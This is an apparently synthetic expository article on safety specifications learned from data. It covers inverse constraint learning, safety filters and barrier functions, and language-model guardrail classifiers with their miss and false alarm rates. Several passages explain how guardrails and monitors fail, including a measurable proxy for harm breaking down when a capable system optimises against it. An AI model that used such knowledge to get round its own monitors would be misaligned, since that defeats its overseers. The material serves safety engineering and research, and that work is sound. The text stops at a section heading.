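# Safety specifications that are learned and revised from operational data

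## What is a learned safety specification, and what could a guarantee about it mean?

A learned safety specification states what a system must not do and is derived wholly or partly from data. The data may be recordings of careful drivers, chat messages that reviewers have marked as harmful, or accident reports. Robots, content filters for language models, and software agents that act for a user can all run under such specifications, and their operators may refit the specification while the system is in service. Refitting complicates guarantees, because a proof or test result applies to one particular specification.

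### The ordinary case

Control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and industrial robots, normally starts from a constraint that somebody wrote down. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form, in which a system has a state x (positions, speeds) and receives a control input u, and the designer requires g(x, u) ≤ 0 at every step, where the function g encodes the limits. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) require a model race car to stay between the edges of the track, drive at 0.1 to 1.5 metres per second, and turn no faster than 60 degrees per second. They then look for a safety certificate, a function whose properties prove that the car can stay within those limits indefinitely.

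*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of producing such a proof among a safety specification, a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings) and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. If the specification or the world model is wrong, the proof is still valid mathematically but doesn't apply to the real situation. This risk is tolerable in controller design because writing specifications there is routine, as the paper points out, and nobody disputes what "off the track" means.

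### Why some constraints come from data

It is hard to write a formal specification for the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about the edge cases. Physical systems have a milder version of this problem. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over. This requirement is easy to state but hard to write as a function of slope, soil and speed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the gap a driver keeps when merging onto a highway, which is short in slow, dense traffic and good weather but much longer in rain at speed. Experienced drivers respect this constraint without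 being able to state it, and inverse constraint learning tries to recover it from their behaviour.

The safety requirements for a machine with learned components are sometimes scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and expectations that no one recorded, a problem that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls a "specification bottleneck". A complete list may also be impossible to write. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a foolproof specification could require spelling out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours.

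Safety requirements can also change after release. Wang and colleagues note that safety constraints in changing environments may evolve and that designers cannot fully specify them in advance. Users find new uses, attackers find new methods, and the people in charge change their minds about what to forbid. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) reports experiments with three classifiers that screen language-model traffic. The experiments added a clause to the written policy under which agreeing to help with a harmful request counts as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers had never been trained on such a clause.

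A drawback of learned constraints is that they are often neural networks, which nobody can read and object to as they could a written constraint. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications that combine the two, with logic at the top level and learned components underneath. Engineers might write "keep two metres from any pedestrian" by hand and use a trained network to determine what counts as a pedestrian.

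The *intended constraint* is what the people responsible want forbidden. The *fitted constraint* is the approximation of it that the learning method produced from the data.

### A car, a wall and a filter

Consider a car that drives straight at a wall and cannot swerve. Its state consists of its distance d to the wall and its speed v. The constraint is that the car must not hit the wall. The *failure set* is the set of states in which the harm has already happened, here those in which the car has reached the wall while still moving.

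A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop if it brakes at a constant rate a. At 10 m/s, with maximum braking of 5 m/s², that distance is 100/10 = 10 metres. If the car is 9 metres from a wall at that speed, then even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall about 1.4 seconds later at roughly 3 m/s. A monitor that only looks for collisions would still report no problem at 9 metres, because the car hasn't touched anything yet.

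The *unsafe set* consists of the failure set and the states with d < v²/2a. From any of these states, nothing the system does can prevent failure. Control engineers also call this set the *backward reachable tube* because they compute it backwards from the failure set, using the system's dynamics. Roboticists call it the region of inevitable collision, and the states in it inevitable collision states. *Inevitable collision states* defines these states formally, accounting for the motion of both the robot and the obstacles. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* shows that the region nearly coincides with the obstacle at low speed and grows with the square of the speed. At 20 m/s, the same car needs 40 metres to stop. In the general definition given by Qadri and colleagues, a state is safe if some way of controlling the system keeps it out of the failure set forever, whatever the disturbances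 do, and every other state is unsafe.

Such lost positions occur in practice. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into the path of driving models, includes cases with a look-ahead of half a second. In 22% of those cases in one data set and 28% in another, no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² prevents the collision. The wall determines the failure set, but the unsafe set also depends on the brakes, the tyres and the road. For example, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² stops from 10 m/s in 6.25 metres, so at that speed it is safe 9 metres from the wall.

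A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces it if the constraint forbids it. Wang and colleagues describe its parts: a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, a monitor that checks whether the proposed action preserves safety, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action if it doesn't. For the car, the monitor computes the margin d − v²/2a that the proposed action would leave, and the fallback is full braking. A driving filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) works much like this, except that below a threshold it blends braking with the driving policy's own command. If the car starts in a safe state, and the monitor is right about what the fallback can achieve, the filtered car stays safe indefinitely. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the same design to generative AI and notes that a filter with a weak fallback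 has to intervene more often. For example, if the car's brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², its filter must act 20 metres from the wall.

A safety filter around a language model or an AI agent is a *guardrail*. There is no known formula like v²/2a for harmful text, so the monitor is commonly a classifier, a trained model that gives each item a score. The guardrail blocks the item if the score exceeds a threshold. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases the guardrail lets through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

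The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, the miss rate is 10% and the false alarm rate is 2%. The guardrail then blocks 90 harmful messages and lets 10 through. It also blocks 198 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so more than two thirds of the messages it blocks are harmless.

### The revision loop

Once a filter is in service, its mistakes become data for revising the constraint. The system *operates* under the current version. Its operators *collect* labelled traffic, near misses and incident reports, *fit* a new version and *test* it. An authorized person *approves* it, the operators *release* it, and the loop begins again. A *revision* is the replacement of one version of the fitted constraint by another.

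- **A robot.** The method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the errors that a learned filter makes in operation to adjust the threshold at which the fallback takes over, and can carry the adjustment from one task to the next.
- **A language-model guardrail.** When an alarm signals that traffic has changed, the deployer in Sandoval and Topcu's scheme labels a sample, refits a small correcting layer on top of the classifier, tests it on held-out items, and retrains the classifier itself only if no refit passes within the labelling budget.
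- **An agent's rule set.** *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repairs an agent's logical rules during operation, weakening them only when necessary, and builds a new filter from the repaired rules.

Real loops combine some of the steps. A formula updates the robot's threshold, so whoever approves the method approves the formula once and never sees the individual values.

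### Three claims under one word

"Guaranteed safe" can mean at least three things when it refers to a system of this kind.

1. **Obedience:** the system obeys the fitted constraint.
2. **Coverage:** the fitted constraint forbids everything that the intended constraint forbids.
3. **Adequacy:** obeying the intended constraint prevents the harm.

The car can fail on each of them separately. Suppose engineers fitted its stopping distance to data from dry roads and got 10 metres at 10 m/s. If the brakes respond late and the car is 9 metres from the wall while still moving at 10 m/s, it has disobeyed the fitted constraint. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 20 metres to stop, so it can obey the fitted constraint and still hit the wall, because the constraint permits states that the engineers meant to forbid. The car can also satisfy the intended constraint by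 stopping short of the wall every time, but brake so abruptly that the vehicle behind runs into it and someone is hurt.

Coverage requires only that the fitted constraint forbid everything the intended constraint forbids. If it also forbids more, it causes false alarms, which waste money and try people's patience, but it still doesn't miss any violation of the intended constraint.

Engineers have long separated verification (does the product meet its specification?) from validation (was it the right specification?). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, phrases the validation question as "did I build the right system?", and its 2026 edition treats verification as a separate area of work. In AI safety, *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) borrows from Ortega and Maini the distinction between an ideal specification, which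 the designer intended, and a design specification, which the designer implemented. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds a revealed objective, which best describes what actually happens. The gap between ideal and design corresponds roughly to coverage, and the gap between design and revealed to obedience. The scheme leaves out adequacy because the ideal objective describes good behaviour by definition. The people responsible for a real system can want the wrong thing, or too little, so adequacy has to be listed separately here.

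### Adding up the failures

Suppose that during one unit of operation, such as a drive or a conversation, the system violates the fitted constraint with probability at most δ (obedience). Suppose also that it does something the intended constraint forbids but the fitted constraint allows with probability at most ε (coverage). Then the probability that it violates the intended constraint during that unit is at most δ + ε.

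Now suppose the system violates the intended constraint. Either the fitted constraint forbade that behaviour too, which is a failure of obedience, or it allowed the behaviour, which is a failure of coverage. There is no other case. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(the system violates the intended constraint) ≤ δ + ε.

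The bound holds even if the two kinds of failure are not independent. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.02 the bound is 0.021, and proving that the system always obeys the learned specification would lower it only to 0.02. Bounding the harm itself requires another term for cases where the system respects the intended constraint but harm still occurs.

Most of the available mathematics concerns δ. In a second case study, on a faster and more realistic race car, Wang and colleagues checked learned certificates against a million simulated starting states. They established with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ that at most 1% of the states in the certified set are unsafe. This result is strong, but it covers only two-second runs under conditions like those in the test, and it takes the edges of the track as given. Even a formal proof leaves δ above zero if the world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate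 that if the model errs with probability at most p at each of n steps, a proven policy meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 37% for p = 0.001 and a thousand steps.

Evidence about ε is much rougher than a 1% bound at near-certain confidence. Sandoval and Topcu had a language model apply the written policy and used its judgements as the standard of correctness. The model agreed with human labels on about 92% of the items in one data set and 93% in the other, so even a guardrail that matched it perfectly would disagree with the human reviewers on seven or eight items in a hundred. Some of those disagreements are false alarms, which don't count towards ε, and the reviewers' labels are only a stand-in for what the deployer wants.

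The miss rate is not the same as ε, because it is a share of the harmful cases, while ε also depends on how often harmful cases arrive. In the example with 10,000 messages, the miss rate is 10%, but the chance that a given message is both harmful and missed is 0.1%. If an attack raises the harmful share from 1% to 30%, that chance rises to 3% with no change in the classifier. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may track people's judgement well in normal situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. More data will not necessarily solve this, because most sources of data, even in unlimited amounts, fail to single out one underlying set of preferences. One response, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is to keep several plausible interpretations of the specification and block an action if any of them gives too high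 a probability of violation. This covers more of the possible interpretations but causes more false alarms.

After a revision, both δ and ε need to be estimated again. Suppose the engineers add data from wet roads and the required distance at 10 m/s rises from 10 metres to 20. Coverage improves, but a car that obeyed the old constraint and is 15 metres from the wall at that speed violates the new one as soon as it takes effect, so the old figure for δ no longer applies. Now suppose that data from better tyres bring the distance down to 6.25 metres. A car that kept to the old limit automatically satisfies the new one, but it will use the extra room and enter states that the old filter kept it out of, where nobody has measured δ or ε. A refitted classifier can become stricter on some cases and laxer on others at the same time, including cases that the revision was never meant to change.

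## How are constraints inferred from behaviour, and what does the result capture?

Inverse constraint learning uses recordings of people who obeyed a constraint. The recordings show only what these people did, so the method has to infer what is forbidden from what they avoided.

### The inference problem

Most of the methods describe the system as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, takes an action a, earns a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state according to fixed dynamics. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and J(π, r) is the total reward it earns on average. A constraint adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit on J(π, c), the average total cost. If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, the constraint is hard, and the system may never enter a forbidden state. If the limit is above zero, the constraint is soft, and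 the system may incur some cost as long as the average total stays within the limit.

Inverse constraint learning reverses planning, which computes a policy from a reward and a constraint. Engineers supply the reward, the dynamics or a simulator, and demonstrations by an expert who obeyed the constraint. The algorithm returns a constraint that would explain why the expert passed up behaviour with a higher reward. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) presents an algorithm that samples trajectories that would have earned more than the demonstrated ones, assumes they are unsafe, and solves an integer program for an unsafe set consistent with both the demonstrated and the sampled trajectories.

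The reward has to be given because demonstrations alone are not enough to tell it apart from the constraint. A driver who stays at 80 km/h may be obeying a limit or saving fuel. Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that most researchers in the field fix the reward to make the problem solvable. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) gives the same reason for taking the reward as known and learning only one constraint function.

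### A detour around one cell

Suppose a robot crosses a three-by-three grid of cells, from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right side. It moves up, down, left or right, loses one point per move, never re-enters a cell, and must arrive within four moves. Seven paths fit these rules. The straight path through the centre cell takes two moves. The other six take four moves, and four of them also cross the centre. Only the paths along the top and bottom rows avoid it. The expert takes the top row.

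*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the expert is noisily optimal, so better paths are more likely but worse ones still occur. The probability of a path is e^R/Z, where R is the path's total reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted paths. The straight path is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as any four-move path. Its probability is 7.4/13.4, or 55%, and that of each four-move path is 7.5%.

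With no constraint, the expert's path had a probability of 7.5%. If the centre is forbidden, that path is one of two that remain, each with a probability of 50%. In general, forbidding something removes paths and spreads their probability over the rest. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated path. Forbidding the centre cell removes 85%, the bottom-middle cell 22%, and each bottom corner 15%.

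Once the centre is forbidden, forbidding the bottom-middle cell as well raises the probability of the demonstration from 50% to 100%, although nothing suggests a hazard there. The expert happened to choose one of two equally good detours. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of states and actions may be a constraint, maximum likelihood always forbids everything absent from the demonstrations. Their algorithm instead adds one state, action or feature at a time, and stops when the next addition improves the fit by less than a threshold. After each step, the greedily chosen set has removed at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size could remove.

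The algorithm measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted distribution of paths is from the observed one, and uses a threshold of 0.1. With one demonstration, forbidding the bottom-middle cell improves the fit by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm would still wrongly forbid that cell. A second demonstration, along the bottom row, prevents this mistake.

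Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on people. They recorded 16 volunteers crossing a space with an obstacle in the middle of the floor, and divided the space into cells one foot wide. They had already learned the reward from people walking through the same space when it was empty, so the algorithm inferred constraints relative to that baseline. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, along with three free cells. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but risked more false constraints.

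The method requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. In the small room, a single recording of a robot crossing the centre would permanently rule out that cell as a candidate constraint. This is a serious weakness when the data are unscreened operating logs, because one careless crossing would delete the constraint at the next refit.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood but replaces the list of forbidden items with a trained function that gives each state and action a probability of being safe. This extends the approach to continuous states such as positions and speeds.

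### Keeping several constraints in play

Bayesian methods assign probabilities to the candidate constraints instead of choosing one. Suppose that, in the small room, one candidate forbids only the centre and a larger one also forbids the bottom-middle cell. The engineers initially assign 90% to the smaller constraint and 10% to the larger. The expert's walk along the top row has a probability of 50% under the smaller constraint and 100% under the larger, so the probability of the smaller constraint falls to 0.45/0.55, or 82%. After three walks along the top row, it is 53%. One walk along the bottom row then eliminates the larger constraint.

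This calculation is easy for two hypotheses but intractable for a neural network. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that Bayesian methods usually approximate the distribution with a simpler one and return its mean as a single estimate. The mean alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. For example, a value of one half for a state can reflect conflicting evidence or no evidence.

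*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) relaxes the requirement that demonstrations be flawless. People sort the demonstrations into groups and rank the groups, and the method infers constraints of varying severity from the ranking. It can therefore learn from recordings of violations, which suits a system whose operators collect incidents as well as successes.

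### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the problem as a game between a policy player and a constraint player, which are two optimisation steps with opposed objectives. Writing π_E for the expert's policy, the steps are:

- **Policy step:** choose π to maximise J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c).
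- **Constraint step:** choose c to maximise J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), averaged over the policies found so far.

The policy step finds the most rewarding behaviour that is no worse than the expert's under the current constraint. The constraint step then searches for a cost function that separates this behaviour from the expert's as sharply as possible. In the small room, the policy first goes straight through the centre, the constraint step assigns the centre a high cost, and the policy switches to a detour.

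Kim and colleagues prove that one of the constraints their method produces yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. The policy's cost under the *true* constraint exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T, where T is the number of time steps and ε̄ is an average error that shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The proof assumes that the expert is safe, though not necessarily optimal, and that the true constraint belongs to the class of functions that the constraint step searches. The bound holds only for the task that the expert demonstrated, and the fitted constraint may still put the forbidden region in the wrong place.

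A constraint fitted to demonstrations of a single task is often much too strict. Researchers commonly train policies with an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices random. These policies visit every reachable state at least occasionally, so the step that fits the constraint is rewarded for forbidding every state the expert did not visit. Kim and colleagues therefore combine demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is serving or clearing up, and the two jobs take it to different places.

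One sufficient condition in the paper for recovering the constraint exactly across tasks is to have as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, with each expert giving up reward because of the constraint. The small room, with nine cells and four moves, would need 36 policies. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery too strong a goal and prove a weaker result. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, a large enough sample of them yields a constraint that works well on average for new tasks from that distribution. The result does not cover a robot that acquires a new kind of job after release, because that job is outside the distribution.

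The idea was tested in a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot could walk through the walls but was penalised for doing so. The constraint learned from one task contained spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Averaging ten separately learned constraints, or taking their maximum, also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls. In simpler tests, on a speed limit and a boundary line, the method recovered the true constraint when it searched only linear functions of the relevant quantity.

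### Safe sets without a known reward

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the reward is known. For example, a fleet operator may have recordings of many drivers without knowing where each was going or how rushed they were. The method summarises each driver's policy by the average totals of a few features and assumes every cost is a weighted sum of these features.

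Suppose driver A averages 4 seconds of tailgating and 1 hard stop per trip, driver B averages 0 seconds and 3 hard stops, and both are within the unknown limits. A car that imitates A on half its trips and B on the other half averages 2 seconds and 2 hard stops. Because costs are weighted sums of these two features, the car must also be within the limits. The safe set consists of all such mixtures, called the convex hull of the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in this set is safe and that no larger set has this guarantee without further assumptions.

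The method's drawback is its caution. A third driver with 0 seconds of tailgating and 1 hard stop is as good as or better than both others on each feature, yet the set excludes this driver because the method doesn't assume that less of either is better. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of old behaviour cannot generalise in any meaningful way and may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues answer this in part by proving that if the demonstrators are optimal or nearly so, and new tasks resemble theirs, the loss compared with the best safe policy goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate. "Safe" here also means safe on average over many trips, so a mixture can satisfy every limit and still contain a dangerous trip.

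Lindner and colleagues show that the seemingly simpler approach of inferring a reward that already includes the penalties, and then maximising it, can fail. Suppose the rules allow a risky shortcut on one trip in ten, and the best policy takes it at random on 10% of trips. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must give the two routes equal value, so taking the shortcut every time is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

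| Approach | What it assumes about the expert | Reward | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (Scobee and Sastry) | Close to optimal, never violates the constraint | Known | A list of forbidden states, actions or features |
| Bayesian (*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*) | As above, plus prior beliefs about constraints | Known | Probabilities over constraints, often reduced to a mean |
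| Game (Kim and colleagues) | Safe, possibly suboptimal | Known for every task | A cost function |
| Convex hull (Lindner and colleagues) | Safe; near-optimal only for convergence | Unknown | A set of policies that are safe on average |

### What demonstrations cannot show

If the small room had another column of cells to the left of the start, with a stairwell in it, a robot heading right would have no reason to go there, and no path of four moves or fewer would do so without re-entering a cell. Forbidding the stairwell would therefore remove no paths, so the demonstrations would be exactly as likely with the prohibition as without it. Similarly, in a larger grid that Scobee and Sastry simulated, the true constraint ruled out diagonal moves up and to the left, but the algorithm never identified it because agents heading right would almost never have made those moves anyway.

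Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general classification. Actions that the expert takes are permitted. An action that the expert never takes violates the constraint if it would earn more reward than the expert's own policy. Otherwise it is "non-critical", and there are no grounds to forbid it. Many constraints fit these rules equally well, so Yue and colleagues aim to recover all of them.

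The gap becomes dangerous when the reward changes. If the robot later has to fetch something from the far left, its shortest path may go through the stairwell, and the fitted constraint would let it enter. The missing prohibition added nothing to ε under the old tasks but may add a great deal under the new one. More demonstrations of the old tasks would not have helped.

An expert who falls short of the best safe behaviour causes the opposite error. If people walk around the centre cell because they like the view from the window, the algorithm still infers a hazard. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* predicts that, given suboptimal experts, its method will find some other constraint under which their behaviour would be optimal.

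### The fitted constraint depends on the demonstrator's brakes

Even with near-optimal experts and well-chosen tasks, it is not obvious whether the algorithm recovers the failure set (in the example, the car has hit the wall) or the larger unsafe set (the car can no longer avoid hitting it). Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal algorithm recovers the unsafe set, although much of the literature had assumed it was the failure set.

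Their argument begins with a lemma about two experts who maximise the same measure of performance. One must never enter the failure set, and the other must never enter the unsafe set. The lemma states that the two have exactly the same optimal policies. A policy that stays out of the failure set must also stay out of the unsafe set, since failure is certain from there. The unsafe set contains the failure set, so a policy that stays out of the unsafe set avoids both. Recordings of safe driving therefore cannot show which of the two sets the driver was trying to avoid.

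The theorem then identifies the set that one round of exact inverse constraint learning returns. It assumes that both the expert and the learner maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, and the learner starts with no constraint at all. A classifier c is trained to score the learner's states above the expert's. Formally, it maximises the average of log σ(c(s⁺) − c(s⁻)), where s⁺ is a state that the learner visited, s⁻ is a state that the expert visited, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The best classifier is the log-ratio

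c(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) ),

where ρ(s) measures how often each policy visits the state s.

The ratio c(s) is infinite exactly on the unsafe set. The entropy bonus makes the unconstrained learner visit every state, so the numerator is always positive. The expert never enters the unsafe set, so the denominator is zero there and c(s) is infinite. The expert's own entropy bonus makes it visit every other state at least occasionally, so c(s) is finite outside the unsafe set.

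With real data, the score separates safe states from unsafe ones less cleanly. If the learner spends 2% of its time in some state and the expert 1%, the score is ln 2 ≈ 0.7. If the expert spends only 0.01% there, the score is ln 200 ≈ 5.3, though the state is just as safe. A small data set may not include that state, which then looks the same as a state from which a crash is certain. Qadri and colleagues concede that their assumption that the expert covers the entire safe region is hard to satisfy in practice. They show that the result also holds if demonstrations from several tasks together cover the region.

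They tested the theorem on two simulated vehicles, each described by its position and heading. Both had to steer around a circular obstacle of radius 1 while disturbances pushed them off course. The agile vehicle could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units in either direction, and the sluggish one by up to 0.7. Simulated experts that knew the obstacle's location provided about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals, and the researchers ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task game on each vehicle's data. For comparison, they computed the true unsafe sets numerically on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 points.

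The fitted constraints resembled the computed unsafe sets, and Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the experts rarely visited. The sluggish vehicle's fitted constraint was visibly larger than the obstacle, while the agile vehicle's unsafe set was almost the same as the obstacle. This helps to explain the earlier assumption, since most published tests used agile systems, where the unsafe set and the obstacle are hard to tell apart. The experimental evidence comes from one small simulated system with artificial experts, but the lemma doesn't depend on it.

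### When the brakes change

This result means that a learned specification can become outdated even when neither the wall nor anybody's intentions have changed. Suppose engineers fit a filter to recordings of a car that brakes at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the fitted constraint forbids being within 10 metres of the wall. If the brakes then wear until the car manages only 2.5 m/s², it needs 20 metres to stop, but the filter still doesn't intervene until 10. The car will then hit the wall at about 7 m/s, even with the brakes fully on.

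A constraint fitted to demonstrations merges the position of the wall with the strength of the brakes. If the engineers had stored the two separately, they could recompute the stopping distance by putting the new braking figure into v²/2a. To refit the constraint, they need recordings of safe driving with the worn brakes, and they also have to remove or relabel the old recordings, which requires knowing that the brakes have changed. The old log contains cars 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, which was safe at the time. As long as those visits stay in the expert data, ρ_expert is above zero at that state, the log-ratio stays finite, and the refitted constraint may still permit it.

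Qadri and colleagues also analyse transfer between vehicles, but in their cases a planner computes a new policy for the new vehicle and treats the old constraint as a region to avoid. A planner that has to keep the worn car out of the old region, d < v²/10, will start braking 20 metres from the wall, because if it started any later the car could not slow down fast enough to stay out. The filter fails with the same constraint because it checks only whether the car has reached the boundary, and its fallback can no longer brake as hard as the constraint assumes.

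When a planner looks ahead in this way, the usual problem with transfer is excess caution. If the constraint comes from a very agile vehicle, it is nearly the failure set, and by the lemma a less agile vehicle loses nothing by planning around it. If it comes from a sluggish vehicle, an agile one will avoid states that it could have handled. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² but inherits the constraint of one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² stays 20 metres from the wall when 10 metres would be enough. A sluggish vehicle can also be too cautious if it inherits the constraint of a moderately agile one, because it has to avoid every state from which it might drift into the other's unsafe set. In some cases no policy can satisfy the inherited constraint.

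As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several different dynamics, fitting a constraint to each, and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. This intersection should approximate the failure set, from which engineers can compute the unsafe set of whatever vehicle they have. They leave the idea to future work, and it has limits. In the car example, with brakes of 2.5, 5 and 8 m/s², the forbidden distances at 10 m/s are 20, 10 and 6.25 metres. The intersection is 6.25 metres, so it still forbids states in which the car hasn't reached the wall. It would also be dangerous to use as a filter, because it suits only the car with the best brakes. And if any one of the fitted constraints misses a hazard, so does the intersection. Another option in the paper is to fit the constraint to features that don't depend on the dynamics.

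### Recent methods and their tests

A safety filter needs the unsafe set, so the theorem also implies that filters can be built from demonstrations, provided the dynamics stay the same. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) builds directly on this result. A control barrier function B assigns each state a number, and states with B ≥ 0 count as safe. In every such state, at least one control input must keep B from falling below zero. The filter picks the input that meets this condition and is closest to what the ordinary controller proposed. Training a neural network to be such a function requires states labelled safe or unsafe, and Yang and Sibai take these labels from a constraint learned from demonstrations.

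The result was compared with a filter trained on the same simulated states but with the correct labels, so the difference between the two comes from the learned constraint.

| System | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, correct labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Goal reached, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
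| Steered car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the correct ones on the simpler systems but much worse on the quadrotor, which has a six-dimensional state and had only 60 demonstrations. Part of the gap comes from a training shortcut that uses a coarse search over control inputs in place of the barrier function until the last round. Without the shortcut, quadrotor collisions fell to 9.3%. With two older methods that learn barrier functions from demonstrations, the quadrotor crashed in 66% and 75% of runs. Performance also depended heavily on the score at which a state counts as unsafe, which Yang and Sibai set to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.6 depending on the system. They recommend choosing this score on validation data, which assumes that someone can recognise a failure in that data.

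Many methods need examples of forbidden behaviour during training, either from a learner's trial and error or from recordings of careless operation, and both are risky to collect on a real machine. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the examples artificially. They fit a model of the dynamics to safe demonstrations, perturb short stretches of the expert's actions, and simulate the outcomes. If a perturbed stretch has a higher predicted total reward than the expert's own, they treat it as forbidden.

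A lemma justifies this rule under ideal conditions. Suppose the expert's trajectory is the best permitted one, but an alternative stretch followed by the best permitted continuation would earn more. If every step of the alternative were allowed, the whole path would be permitted and the expert's trajectory would not be the best. At least one step must therefore break the constraint. In practice, both the dynamics and the value of the continuation are estimates, so Zhang and colleagues use the rule as an approximate guide.

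In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden regions averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. The main competing method averaged 0.425, even though it also had access to careless recordings. On five simulated robots, there were 35% to 97% fewer constraint violations than with the competing method. For one four-legged robot, violating steps fell from about 88 in 1,000 to about 3. The method still needs a known, differentiable reward and a dynamics model that is accurate away from the demonstrations.

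Zhang and colleagues computed the overlap score in the maze for a robot at rest. A robot at rest outside an obstacle can stay where it is, so at zero speed the unsafe set and the failure set are the same. A high overlap therefore doesn't show which of the two the method has learned, or how the constraint would perform if the robot's brakes changed.

The algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses no explicit constraint. It learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and lowers its estimates for states that don't resemble the demonstrations. A person used a keyboard to give 40 demonstrations, all without violations, for each of four simulated driving and navigation tasks. Compared with a learner that ignored safety, the algorithm reduced the cost of violations by 30% to 92%, but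 its average cost per run was still between 29 and 70, while the person's was zero. On two of the tasks, its reward was also negative, while the person's was clearly positive.

Some of the earlier methods did poorly in the same tests. On one navigation task, two algorithms that learn an explicit constraint had costs of about 63, compared with 49 to 61 for learners with no constraint at all. But one of those two was the safest method on another task, with a cost of about 5, so the ranking depends on the task. Algorithms without an explicit constraint are also harder to maintain. What they learn about forbidden behaviour is spread through their reward estimates, so a reviewer has no separate constraint to inspect, compare with the previous version or replace.

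## How do trained classifiers serve as safety filters, and how are they retrained?

Developers train language-model guardrails on labelled text. They usually have a written policy and can collect or generate both permitted and forbidden messages, so they don't have to infer the constraint from what careful experts avoided in recorded behaviour.

### From a written policy to a threshold

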